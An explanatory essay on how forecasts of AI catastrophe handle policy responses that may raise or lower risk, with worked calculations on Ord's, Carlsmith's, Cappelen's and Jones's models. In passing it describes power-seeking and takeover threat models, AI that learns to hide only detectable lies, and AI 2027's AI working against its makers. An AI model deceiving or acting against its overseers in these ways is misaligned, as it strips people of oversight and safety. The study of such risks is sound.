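# Representing policy responses of uncertain direction in forecasts of AI catastrophe

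## What a catastrophe probability assumes about human responses

A forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a disaster of a stated size, such as human extinction, by a stated date. In public debate it is usually called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports two estimates that reached a wide audience. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford compares these with much lower figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

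These numbers are hard to compare because they concern different events and periods. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed making vague forecasts more precise by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline. But deadlines are easily misreported, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Its summary attaches the 10% to "this decade", which had only a few years left, while the article itself gives Hubinger's window as the next ten years.

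No one computes the probability of an AI catastrophe from a tested model. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of such figures as gut feeling, and Normal Tech's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues the point at length. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and a record of smaller impacts, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have to rely on judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) gave 0.38%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities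 are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Normal Tech's 2026 introduction to a repost of the essay, says the newer estimates are no more rigorous. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of the estimates and to examine what went into them, so that readers can at least see which part to dispute.

One ingredient that forecasters often leave unstated is what people will do about the danger.

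### Responses and the no-response baseline

Astronomers can calculate the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth without making assumptions about human responses. But the chance that the impact ends civilisation depends on whether people could deflect the asteroid or stockpile food in time, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. With AI, human responses matter even more, because people build the hazard itself, and once they come to fear it they may build it more slowly, more carefully, or faster.

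A *response* is any change in what governments, companies or the public do because they perceive AI risk. Its *sign* is negative if it lowers the probability of catastrophe and positive if it raises that probability. *Restraint* means slowing, limiting or setting conditions on AI development for the sake of safety. *Racing* means speeding up development, or cutting safety effort, to stay ahead of a rival. Whether a response is restraint or racing does not settle its sign. For example, restraint would raise the risk if it did little except give the lead to a more careless developer abroad.

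The *no-response baseline* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody changed course because of perceived risk. It still includes plenty of rivalry. *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024, describes how Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business in 2023, and how Google merged its two AI laboratories and directed them to ship products. That contest had a commercial motive and could have happened in much the same way if nobody had worried about catastrophe, so it belongs in the baseline. But if a government accelerates a national programme because it thinks powerful AI would be more dangerous in a rival's hands, its racing counts as a response because it is reacting to perceived risk.

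### Splitting the figure

The law of total probability connects these pieces. If exactly one of several courses of events must happen, an outcome's probability is the sum, over the courses, of each course's probability times the outcome's probability given that course. In his estimate for AI, Ord gives about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. Humanity can't lose control to a system that doesn't exist, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 10%.

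A forecaster can cut the future by response in the same way. Write C for catastrophe and R₁, R₂ and so on for the possible responses, with "no response" as one of them:

P(C) = P(R₁) × P(C | R₁) + P(R₂) × P(C | R₂) + …

The vertical bar means "given". The total on the left is the *headline probability*, the single figure the forecaster gets by averaging over everything in the forecast. The table uses invented numbers and groups all possible responses into two kinds.

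| Course of events | Probability of the course | Risk of catastrophe given the course | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| No response | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Racing | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Headline probability | | | 9% |

Someone with these beliefs could truthfully answer "what is the risk?" with 4%, 9%, 10% or 20%. The 10% is the no-response baseline. The 4% and the 20% are each the risk given one particular response, and a forecaster who quotes either should also state the response it assumes. Only the 9% is an all-in risk, averaged over what people might do. Two forecasters who quote different figures from this list may therefore hold the same beliefs, while two who both say "10%" may disagree widely if one means the baseline and the other means the average.

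The condition attached to a catastrophe probability can get lost when someone repeats it. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training language models from human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a series of public lectures in 2026. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give his view that building AI "as fast and as easily as we could" would make the chance of an AI takeover something like a coin flip. In his spoken introduction to the same lectures, Wiblin gives the risk as perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". The first condition could well involve developers dropping precautions they already take, whereas the second means carrying on roughly as now, which is much closer to a no-response baseline. Christiano also expects the danger to remain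 exceptionally high under realistic policy responses, but he doesn't attach a number to that expectation, and readers can't derive his overall probability from the coin-flip figure.

### Ord's one in six

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains probably the best-known set of such estimates, and he was unusually explicit about what they assume. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six from all causes, with unaligned AI the largest single contributor at one in ten. By existential catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction. He told Wiblin and Koehler that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone, since a system that took control might find people too interesting to destroy.

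Ord's estimate of one in six already accounts for a serious effort to reduce the danger. In the same interview he said that it is "not a business as usual estimate", and that his best guess for business as usual, in which humanity mostly ignores these risks, is about one in three. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, of which people will probably remove one and could remove both if they responded well enough. He expected this effort because he thought that the technologies would produce warning signs too strong to ignore as they matured, including near misses, and that the arguments for concern could persuade almost anyone.

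Ord's one in three is close to a no-response baseline, and his one in six is an all-in risk. The one in three is not an exact match because it assumes business as usual. When Koehler asked whether that meant extending present efforts into the future rather than doing nothing at all, Ord agreed, and added that the idea is hard to define. Present trends might stay at the same level or continue on the same trajectory. If spending on safety has been growing every year, business as usual could mean that it stops growing or that it keeps growing. Ord preferred the all-in figure for his main estimate because a best guess at the chance that something happens is what people normally mean by a probability. He also mentioned that this figure is awkward because anyone writing a warning has to guess how many readers will heed it.

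Nobody can recover the parts from the all-in figure alone. Suppose the only possible courses are a serious effort to reduce the risk and business as usual, which carries a one in three risk of catastrophe. The all-in risk is then one in six if the effort is certain to happen and halves the risk, if it has a 50% chance of happening and eliminates the risk, or if it has an 80% chance of happening and lowers the risk to one in eight. These are very different views of politics and of how tractable the problem is. Ord's image of the bullets suggests a probable but partial success, though he did not give the weights.

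Ord's two totals also combine the risks from every cause. He named AI and engineered pandemics as the risks where he expected people to wake up to the danger, but in that interview he gave no separate business-as-usual figure for AI. Doubling his one in ten to get one would mean guessing how the effort divides between dangers. MichaelA points out in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord does not seem to specify which failures his one in ten for "unaligned AI" covers, such as whether it includes a system that faithfully serves a malicious owner. Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, and MichaelA suspects that even this is too confident.

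The factor of two between Ord's totals, which is his allowance for responses, could still be meaningful even though the factor of three for uncertainty is larger. If Ord has misjudged how hard it is to control advanced AI, he has probably misjudged both totals in the same direction, so the ratio between them could still be right. The ratio is a separate claim, that human effort will roughly halve the danger, and it can be wrong even if he is right about how hard control is.

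### Odds, log-odds and hazard

Probabilities are awkward for describing how much a response changes a risk, because they can't go below 0 or above 1. A response can add ten percentage points to a 10% risk, for example, but not to a 95% risk. Modellers therefore often work on another scale and convert the result back to a probability.

*Odds* are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a 10% risk has odds of 0.1/0.9, about 0.11, or 1 to 9. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, about −2.2 for the same risk. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50% and have no upper or lower limit, so a shift of any size still gives a possible probability. *Cumulative hazard*, written H, is the sum of the risk rates over a period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 10% risk corresponds to an H of about 0.105, or a rate of roughly 1% a year for ten years. Hazard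 is convenient when a response changes both how long a danger lasts and how intense it is.

The same response can look larger or smaller depending on whether its effect is measured in probability or odds. Ord's step from one in three to one in six halves the probability but cuts the odds by 60%, from 1:2 to 1:5. The choice of scale also affects the average when a response could either raise or lower the risk.

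### Responses whose sign is in dispute

By 2024 Ord had four more years of human responses to consider. In his talk he distinguishes changes in a risk caused by human action from changes in how large it appears because of new evidence. Emission cuts lowered the danger from climate change, while better estimates of how strongly the climate reacts to carbon showed that the danger had been smaller than feared. On AI, he called the racing bad and the improved governance good, judged the overall picture mixed, and kept his estimate at roughly one in ten.

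Fear of a catastrophe does not always make people more careful. Ord suggested to Wiblin and Koehler that the clearer it is that a system would be catastrophic, the less likely anyone is to finish building it, but he had only limited confidence in this argument. The prospect of mutual destruction gave states a reason to build nuclear weapons, and when estimates of a danger differ, the people who think it is small are the ones who go ahead.

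Informed people disagree about whether several of the main policies would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A pause in frontier development would buy time for safety work, but Christiano, who favours one, fears that powerful systems would leak or be stolen while their developers held them back, as thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A domestic risk limit would legally cap the danger that a country's own developers may create, but if one country holds off, others might run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk, a worry Ord voiced in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020). Export controls, such as those the United States placed on advanced chips in October 2022, may slow a rival or spur it to build its own supply. A state-led project could make development more secure by centralising it, or could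 turn commercial competition into military competition. A treaty might restrain all the major developers or only those that comply with it.

In the invented table, restraint had a 50% chance and racing 20%. Exchanging those two weights raises the headline probability from 9% to 13.8%, above the no-response baseline of 10%, with no change in the technology. A forecaster who cannot tell which weights are right still has to publish a number. Not knowing whether the response will raise or lower the risk may only widen the range around that number, or it may change the number itself.

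## How forecasts end up counting only responses that lower risk

Forecasters who are unsure whether a policy response would raise or lower risk can still publish a figure that assumes it would lower risk. This assumption usually comes from the structure of the calculation rather than the numbers they put into it, so it is easy to miss.

Varying r, the quantity that stands for the response, shows whether a model counts only responses that lower risk. Setting r to the value that means nobody reacts gives the no-response baseline, P₀. If the risk P(r) is at or below the baseline for every value the model allows, so that P(r) ≤ P₀, the model is *one-sided*. If some values give a risk above the baseline and others give one below it, the model is *two-sided*.

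A model is one-sided if it doesn't allow for a policy response raising risk, however unlikely that is. If a forecaster gives a response a 2% chance of backfiring, a reader who disagrees can change the figure to 20% and recalculate. A one-sided model has no such figure to change.

### Adding a step to a chain of premises

One common way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to break it into steps that must all happen and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. His argument concerns "APS systems", meaning AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands what it could gain from power over people.

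| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
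| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| Product | about 5% |

Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He uses the word "correction" for people noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. The table has no separate line for correction because he includes it in his estimates for the fourth and fifth premises. He gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects weaker systems to misbehave first, which would give people a warning they could act on. He gives the fifth a 60% chance of being false, partly because the world might bring the problem under control after a trillion dollars of damage.

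Applying the test to the fifth premise alone shows that the product can't exceed 12.8%. It reaches that figure if correction is certain to fail, which puts the premise at 100%, the highest a probability can be.

The same limit applies to any step that a forecaster adds to the end of a chain. Write p₁ to pₙ for the existing premises and c for the chance that a correction or a ban succeeds:

P(C) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × (1 − c)

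Suppose someone takes Carlsmith's 5.1% and adds a 30% chance that governments ban the dangerous systems in time. The result is 5.1% × 0.7, or 3.6%. With c at zero it is 5.1% again, and there is no way to get 6%. (This particular addition has a second fault. Carlsmith has already allowed for some such responses, so the new step counts them twice.)

The multiplication itself is sound, but the model is one-sided because it assumes that a failed response leaves everything else unchanged. A government's failed attempt to ban a technology may still change who builds it, how openly they work, and how much they know about making it safe, all of which affect the premises earlier in the chain. Carlsmith himself gives examples of responses that could do harm, such as developers penalising a system for lying, which may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. He also describes the decline of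 nuclear power in countries like the United States, due partly to high-profile accidents, as plausibly harmful on balance.

Adding steps can also lower the estimate for a purely psychological reason. Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer chain tends to produce a smaller product. Adding three safeguards, each with a 90% chance of failing, would cut his estimate from 5.1% to 3.7%, even if the forecaster chose 90% only because 99% felt overconfident.

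### Layers of protection

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years, rather than steps that lead to catastrophe. They name four. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful. *Alignment* means that powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. *Oversight* means that people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to do so. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, and "destroyed" here includes near-extinction and losing the ability to make meaningful choices.

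If t, b, a and o are the chances that each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have failed, the formula is:

P(doom) = (1 − t) × (1 − b) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

If a ban, a technical plateau, alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a "cultural plateau fan", who gives the ban a 30% chance, the technical plateau 5%, alignment 20% and oversight 10%, for a risk of 47.9%. Setting the ban's chance to zero raises the risk to 68.4%, the highest this person's other estimates allow.

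Cappelen and colleagues treat the race between developers as a main obstacle to a ban, because each party hopes for large rewards while everyone bears the risk, and any party that stops leaves its rivals still running. In the formula, though, a race can at most reduce b to zero, which makes the ban layer useless. The formula can't represent fear of AI increasing the risk.

Their text describes a case in which safety work raises the risk. In this "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to halt further development, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. The safety technology prevented an accident that might have led to a ban. To express this in their formula, b would have to fall when o rises, but their sample calculations give each layer a fixed number.

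Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises this kind of model for treating the layers as independent. One objection is that the best means of overseeing powerful AI may well be other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If oversight has a 50% chance of working overall, and half of that chance comes from methods that rely on aligned AI, it has only a 25% chance once alignment has failed. This raises the 6.25% to 9.375%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) Counting bans as a further kind of oversight raises the figure to 10.4%. These numbers depend on giving options equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. Every factor is also still at most one, so each layer can only lower the estimated risk.

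His objection about *reflexivity*, where people's assessment of a risk changes the risk itself, goes further. In his example, a warning shot pushes humanity towards a ban and AI research loses its funding, but a powerful system arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. Researchers have not kept up, so their methods of control are out of date. He also worries, more speculatively, that the system would learn from the record that people had tried to prevent its existence and conclude that they were a threat. The first mechanism depends on safety research losing its funding too. If it kept its funding while development slowed, even a failed ban could help.

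Grossi doesn't estimate the size of this effect, so the reductions in the table are only illustrative. The table starts from the version in which every layer has a 50% chance, then lowers the chance of alignment to 40% and of oversight to 25% if an attempt at a ban fails.

| Case | No technical plateau | No effective ban | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a ban | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
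| Attempt with a 50% chance of success | 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Attempt with a 20% chance of success | 50% | 80% | 60% | 75% | 18% |

With these numbers, attempting a ban lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above about 44%. The original layers, with the same 20% chance of success but no damage from failure, would have put the risk at 10% and made the attempt look worthwhile.

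Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their formula already allows for this, because it uses the chance of oversight *given* that the ban has failed. Grossi accepts that the formula is correct. But "the ban has failed" covers both worlds where nobody tried and worlds where people tried and lost, and the later layers may have quite different chances of success in each. A forecaster who separates the two cases has a two-sided model that still multiplies four factors.

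Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a catch-all layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Grossi notes that a catch-all with a 50% chance would halve the 6.25% to 3.125%, and that if it contained four such stories, each with an even chance of failing, the figure would drop to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for choosing the number. It is also hard to see why a forecast should have an entry for unknown ways of surviving but none for unknown ways of making things worse.

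### Economic models of risk reduction

Economists usually approach the problem as a purchase. A planner gives up some consumption and buys a lower risk in return. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a single representative person who decides how much income to spend on mitigation before a one-time extinction risk. If each of N people spends x, the risk is:

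δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no mitigation, φ is the share of that risk that spending could eliminate, and α measures how effective the spending is. As spending grows from zero, the risk falls from δ₀ towards (1 − φ)δ₀. Since φ lies between 0 and 1 and α is never negative, spending cannot raise the risk.

In the main calibration, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the risk that spending can remove. The optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. By the formula, this lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Jones also ran simulations that drew δ₀, φ, the effectiveness of spending and two other quantities from wide ranges, and the average optimal share exceeded 8% of GDP. The ranges for φ and effectiveness both start at zero, so spending achieves nothing in the worst draws, but it never raises the risk.

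This is a reasonable choice for the question Jones asks, which is how much to invest in mitigation assuming people will develop AI anyway. Most spending on safety research probably does lower the risk or achieve nothing. But the curve would be a poor model of policy as a whole. A forecaster who used it for export controls or a national AI programme would need to allow for negative values of φ. If φ were −0.5, for instance, the same spending would raise the risk from 1% to about 1.33%.

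Widening the range of φ would not be enough, because the planner chooses how much to spend. A planner who expects spending to raise the risk, and who gets nothing else from it, will spend nothing and stay at the baseline. Real responses come from several governments and companies, each of which can make a choice that is sensible for itself but puts the others in more danger. A model with one representative decision-maker can't produce racing because it has no rivals.

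Even in models with a planner, faster growth can raise or lower risk. Jones summarises work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risk but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing it. They suggest that it may then be best to speed up growth to get through this period sooner. Whether this lowers total risk depends on how much it raises the yearly hazard and how much it shortens the period. A hazard of 1% a year for 20 years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.2 and a risk of 18%. If faster growth doubled the yearly hazard but cut the period to 8 years, the risk would fall to 15%. If it cut the period only to 12 years, the risk would rise to 21%. In a model of this kind, mitigation spending may change risk in only one direction while the speed of development can change it in either, so each quantity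 needs its own test.

### Forecasts that leave responses out

Some forecasts include no policy response at all. For example, forecasters may give dates for AI milestones assuming that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The test can't be applied to these forecasts because they include no response to vary. Correcting their dates in only one direction would be justified, since the dates already assume the fastest feasible progress and accounting for policy could only make them later.

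That reasoning doesn't carry over from dates to the probability of catastrophe. Two companies working at the same speed can take very different amounts of care, so a forecast based on top speed is not necessarily a worst case. Christiano's coin flip is closer to a real upper limit because it also assumes that people build AI as *easily* as they can.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander states his conditions unusually clearly. He estimates the chance that the first AI systems humans had no plausible chance of stopping would want to eliminate humanity. He puts it at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, and at 20% given the effort they actually make. The 50% is close to a no-response baseline for that part of the problem, and the gap between the figures is his estimate of how much concern about safety has helped.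 He doesn't give a third figure for companies that cut safety below the normal commercial level because they or their governments fear a rival, so readers who know only these two figures could easily take the 50% for the worst case.

Astral Codex Ten does include a dangerous response elsewhere. If the first such systems leave humanity alive, Alexander sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. One possibility he mentions is that countries about to lose the AI race might launch nuclear weapons at the likely winner. Checking a forecast for one-sidedness therefore requires reading all of its parts, since a response that raises the risk may be listed under a different heading.

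*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the policy response in its story. Its co-author Eli Lifland describes the central decision in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. China has stolen the leading American company's model and is a few months behind, and an employee has leaked signs that the company's AI is working against its makers. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to continue or slow down. In the ending where they continue, which the authors thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a delay of a few months gives enough time for alignment. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if alignment needed more time, but could not make the geopolitics realistic.

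A forecast with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending may still include only responses that lower risk. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, which mostly keeps it on its existing course and is close to no response. The vote is therefore a choice between the baseline and restraint. A response that raised the risk would be a decision to go faster, or to drop existing precautions, *because* the leak had made people afraid of what China might build.

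### Priors that run from 0 to 100%

In the last and simplest of these constructions, a forecaster starts with a baseline P₀ and multiplies it by (1 − r), where r is the share of the risk that human responses remove. The forecaster doesn't know r, so they give it a *prior*, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 100% that expresses what they believe before seeing further evidence. Jones does this with φ in the simulations, making every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

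Such a prior has an average of 50%, so it turns a baseline of 10% into a headline probability of 5%. A forecaster who chooses it to express complete ignorance about how well people will respond therefore publishes a figure that assumes the response will remove half of the danger. A prior with a different shape would change the size of the reduction, but as long as r can't be negative, the headline probability will be lower than the baseline unless the forecaster is certain that the response does nothing.

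A two-sided prior would let r fall below zero. People probably leave out negative values because of how they phrase the question. "How much will mitigation reduce the risk?" assumes that the response lowers risk, and words such as "safeguard", "correction" and "layer of safety" imply the same. Asking how much the risk will *change* once people become afraid of it leaves the sign open.

### When only restraint is left to model

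A model that counts only responses that lower risk is sometimes correct. Suppose a forecaster's starting estimate is already based on an all-out race, in which governments and companies take every shortcut they can. No response could then raise the risk much further, so the forecaster only needs to estimate how far restraint will lower it.

The invented table in the previous section gives a headline probability of 9%. A forecaster can get the same 9% by starting from the 20% risk under racing and applying only reductions: none for racing (weighted 20%), 50% for no response (30%) and 80% for restraint (50%). The average reduction is 55%, and 45% of 20% is 9%. The mistake is to apply only reductions when starting from the 10% baseline, which is the risk if nobody reacts. Racing is then treated as having no effect on risk, and the headline probability comes out at 7%. The two calculations look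 the same on paper, but their starting figures mean different things. A figure that assumes an all-out race should be called a ceiling, since it is well above the risk if nobody reacts.

To find out which case applies, one can ask the forecaster how the starting figure would change on news that two governments had launched crash programmes out of fear of each other. If it would stay the same because the estimate already assumed such programmes, the one-sided model is fine. If it would rise and the model cannot represent the rise, the forecaster has left something out.

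A third possibility is that an earlier premise already accounts for racing. Carlsmith discusses competition at length under deployment, before he reaches correction. To keep up with a competitor, or to stop someone else from releasing a similar system first, developers may release a system they don't fully trust, and each one that takes more risk pushes the others to do the same. He takes these pressures into account in his third and fourth premises. But he also points out that drug companies compete hard without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and liability prevent it, and he leaves open how strong the competition in AI will be. His 5% is therefore an average that gives some weight to racing, not a ceiling or a no-response baseline. Much of the competition he describes is ordinary commercial rivalry, which belongs in a no-response baseline anyway.

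Adding a separate allowance for racing to an estimate of this kind could count racing twice, so the forecaster first has to split the earlier premise into cases with and without racing. As an invented example, suppose that Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise combined a 30% chance of fear-driven racing, with the premise 86% likely, and a 70% chance of no such racing, with the premise 56% likely. If the other premises stay the same, the whole chain gives 6.8% with racing and 4.4% without it, and the weighted average is his original 5.1%. A forecaster who mistook the 65% for the probability without racing, and then added the 30% chance of racing, would raise the fourth premise to 71% and the total to 5.6%. The error is small here, but it grows with the size of the effect and the number of premises that racing affects.

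A forecast can also count mitigation twice. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the respondents were estimating the overall risk, they had already allowed for some mitigation. A modeller who treated their answer as the risk with no spending on mitigation would then subtract the effect of mitigation a second time. Jones uses a much lower figure, 1%.

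Even a definition can hide the overlap. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* warns that terms such as "APS system" already include assumptions about the strategic situation and people's likely responses. So two forecasters who give the same probability that such systems will arrive may have allowed for different amounts of racing before either explicitly adds a response to the forecast.

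## Giving the response a distribution that runs both ways

In the simplest one-sided model, r is the share of the baseline risk that human responses remove, and it ranges from 0 to 100%. Letting r range from −100% to 100% makes the model two-sided, because a negative r means that responses add risk. If every value in that range is equally likely, a baseline of 10% can become anything from 0 to 20%. The average stays at 10%, so the forecaster no longer assumes that people will remove half of the risk.

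This repair works only for modest responses. A forecaster who thinks that racing could triple the risk has to extend the range down to −200%, but can't extend it above 100%, because restraint can't remove more than the whole risk. If every value from −200% to 100% is equally likely, the headline probability is 15%.

A forecaster who thinks a response is as likely to help as to harm also needs to say by how much. Believing that it is equally likely to add or remove five percentage points is different from believing that it is equally likely to quadruple or quarter the odds. Only the first belief always leaves the headline probability unchanged.

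### Adding to the probability

Suppose the response changes the baseline P₀ by X percentage points, where X may be positive or negative. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[P] = P₀ + E[X]

where E means the average over everything the forecaster thinks possible. If X is symmetric around zero, E[X] is zero and the headline probability equals the no-response baseline, whatever that baseline is. An even chance of adding or removing 7 points turns 10% into 17% or 3%, which still average 10%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the outcomes typically lie from their average, is 7 points.

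Someone who is certain that the risk is 10% and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 17% or 3% should accept the same bet on a catastrophe. But the second person's estimate will move by 7 percentage points once it becomes clear which way governments have responded, so finding out early is worth more to them.

This scale causes difficulty because probabilities can't go below zero. If the baseline is 10% and X follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, 16% of the resulting probabilities fall below zero. A modeller might set those values to zero, but this unintentionally raises the average, and so the headline probability, to 10.8%. If X instead has an even chance of adding or removing 20 points, the same fix gives either 30% or zero, which raises the average to 15%.

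### Multiplying the odds

The log-odds scale avoids this problem. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

In this example, the baseline probability is 10%, racing multiplies the odds by 4, and restraint divides them by 4. The baseline odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Racing raises them to 0.444, which is a probability of 30.8% (0.444 / 1.444). Restraint lowers them to 0.028, which is a probability of 2.7%. If racing and restraint are equally likely, the average probability is 16.7%, two thirds higher than the baseline. The table repeats the calculation for a baseline of 90%.

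| | Baseline 10% | Baseline 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline odds | 0.111 | 9 |
| Risk under racing (odds × 4) | 30.8% | 97.3% |
| Risk under restraint (odds ÷ 4) | 2.7% | 69.2% |
| Headline probability with equal chances | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Break-even weight on racing | 26% | 74% |

The same uncertainty raises the forecast when the baseline is low and lowers it when the baseline is high. At a 10% baseline, racing adds 20.8 points and restraint removes only 7.3. At 90%, racing adds only 7.3 points and restraint removes 20.8, because racing can add little to a risk that is already near-certain, while restraint can still remove a lot.

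The dividing line is exactly 50%, whatever the size of the response. If the response multiplies or divides the odds by k, then

rise under racing = (k − 1) P₀ (1 − P₀) / (1 + (k − 1) P₀)

fall under restraint = (k − 1) P₀ (1 − P₀) / (k − (k − 1) P₀)

The numerators are identical, and the rise has the smaller denominator when P₀ is below one half, so the rise is then larger than the fall. Any symmetric distribution on the log-odds scale is made up of such matched pairs, so the result also holds for a bell curve.

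The *break-even weight* is the probability of a risk-raising response at which the headline probability equals the no-response baseline. In this two-outcome model it is

w = (1 + (k − 1) P₀) / (k + 1)

At a baseline of 10% with k = 4, the break-even probability of racing is 1.3/5, or 26%. A forecaster who gives racing more than a 26% chance, and restraint the rest, should publish a figure above 10%, even if restraint is almost three times as likely.

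Counting only restraint can therefore distort a forecast badly, even when restraint is the more likely response. If restraint is certain, the risk is 2.7%. If there is a 74% chance of restraint and a 26% chance of no response, the risk is 4.6%. But if the 26% is instead the chance of racing, the risk is 10%, the same as if no one responded at all.

When the baseline is below 50%, the break-even weight falls as the effect gets larger. It is close to one half for a response that barely changes the odds, and 37% for a factor of 2. As k grows without limit, the weight falls towards the baseline, because racing then makes catastrophe certain and restraint makes it impossible, so the chance of catastrophe equals the chance of racing.

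Ord's totals for all existential risks give a less artificial example. His estimate falls from one in three under business as usual to one in six all-in, which divides the odds by 2.5. Suppose a critic accepted the one in three but thought that racing might multiply the odds by 2.5 instead, for a risk of 56%. The critic would have to give racing a 43% chance for it to cancel the expected benefit of restraint, which is a strong claim about politics. If the two responses are equally powerful, Ord's conclusion that responses will lower the total requires only that the harmful one be somewhat less likely than the helpful one, not confidence that everyone will respond well.

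### Why the average moves

The mean shifts because probability plotted against log-odds is an S-shaped curve. At 10%, the curve gets steeper to the right, so a step up in log-odds raises the probability more than an equal step down lowers it. At 90%, the curve flattens to the right, so the step down has the larger effect. The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average point, and if it bends downwards, the average is no higher. A straight line doesn't bend, so adding the adjustment directly to the probability leaves the mean unchanged.

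For small responses, the curvature gives a rough formula. If s is the standard deviation of the response in log-odds, then

shift in the mean ≈ ½ P₀ (1 − P₀)(1 − 2P₀) s²

standard deviation of the risk ≈ P₀ (1 − P₀) s

The factor (1 − 2P₀) changes sign when P₀ is 50%. In the worked example, s is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the formulas give a mean of 16.9% and a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. The exact values are 16.7% and 14.0 points, so the approximation is fairly close even for a response this large.

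The shift in the mean grows with the square of s, while the spread grows in proportion to s. If the response only doubles or halves the odds, the risk is 18.2% or 5.3%. The standard deviation falls to 6.5 points, a little under half of its earlier value. The mean is 11.7%, so the shift is only about a quarter of its earlier size. Uncertainty about the response widens the range, but it moves the headline probability substantially only when the response is powerful.

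Very wide distributions give strange results on this scale. If the response is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 100, a 10% baseline becomes 91.7% or 0.1%, with a mean of 46%. As the factor grows, the mean approaches 50% regardless of the baseline. A forecaster who chose a very wide distribution to express total ignorance about human responses would therefore discard what they knew about the technology.

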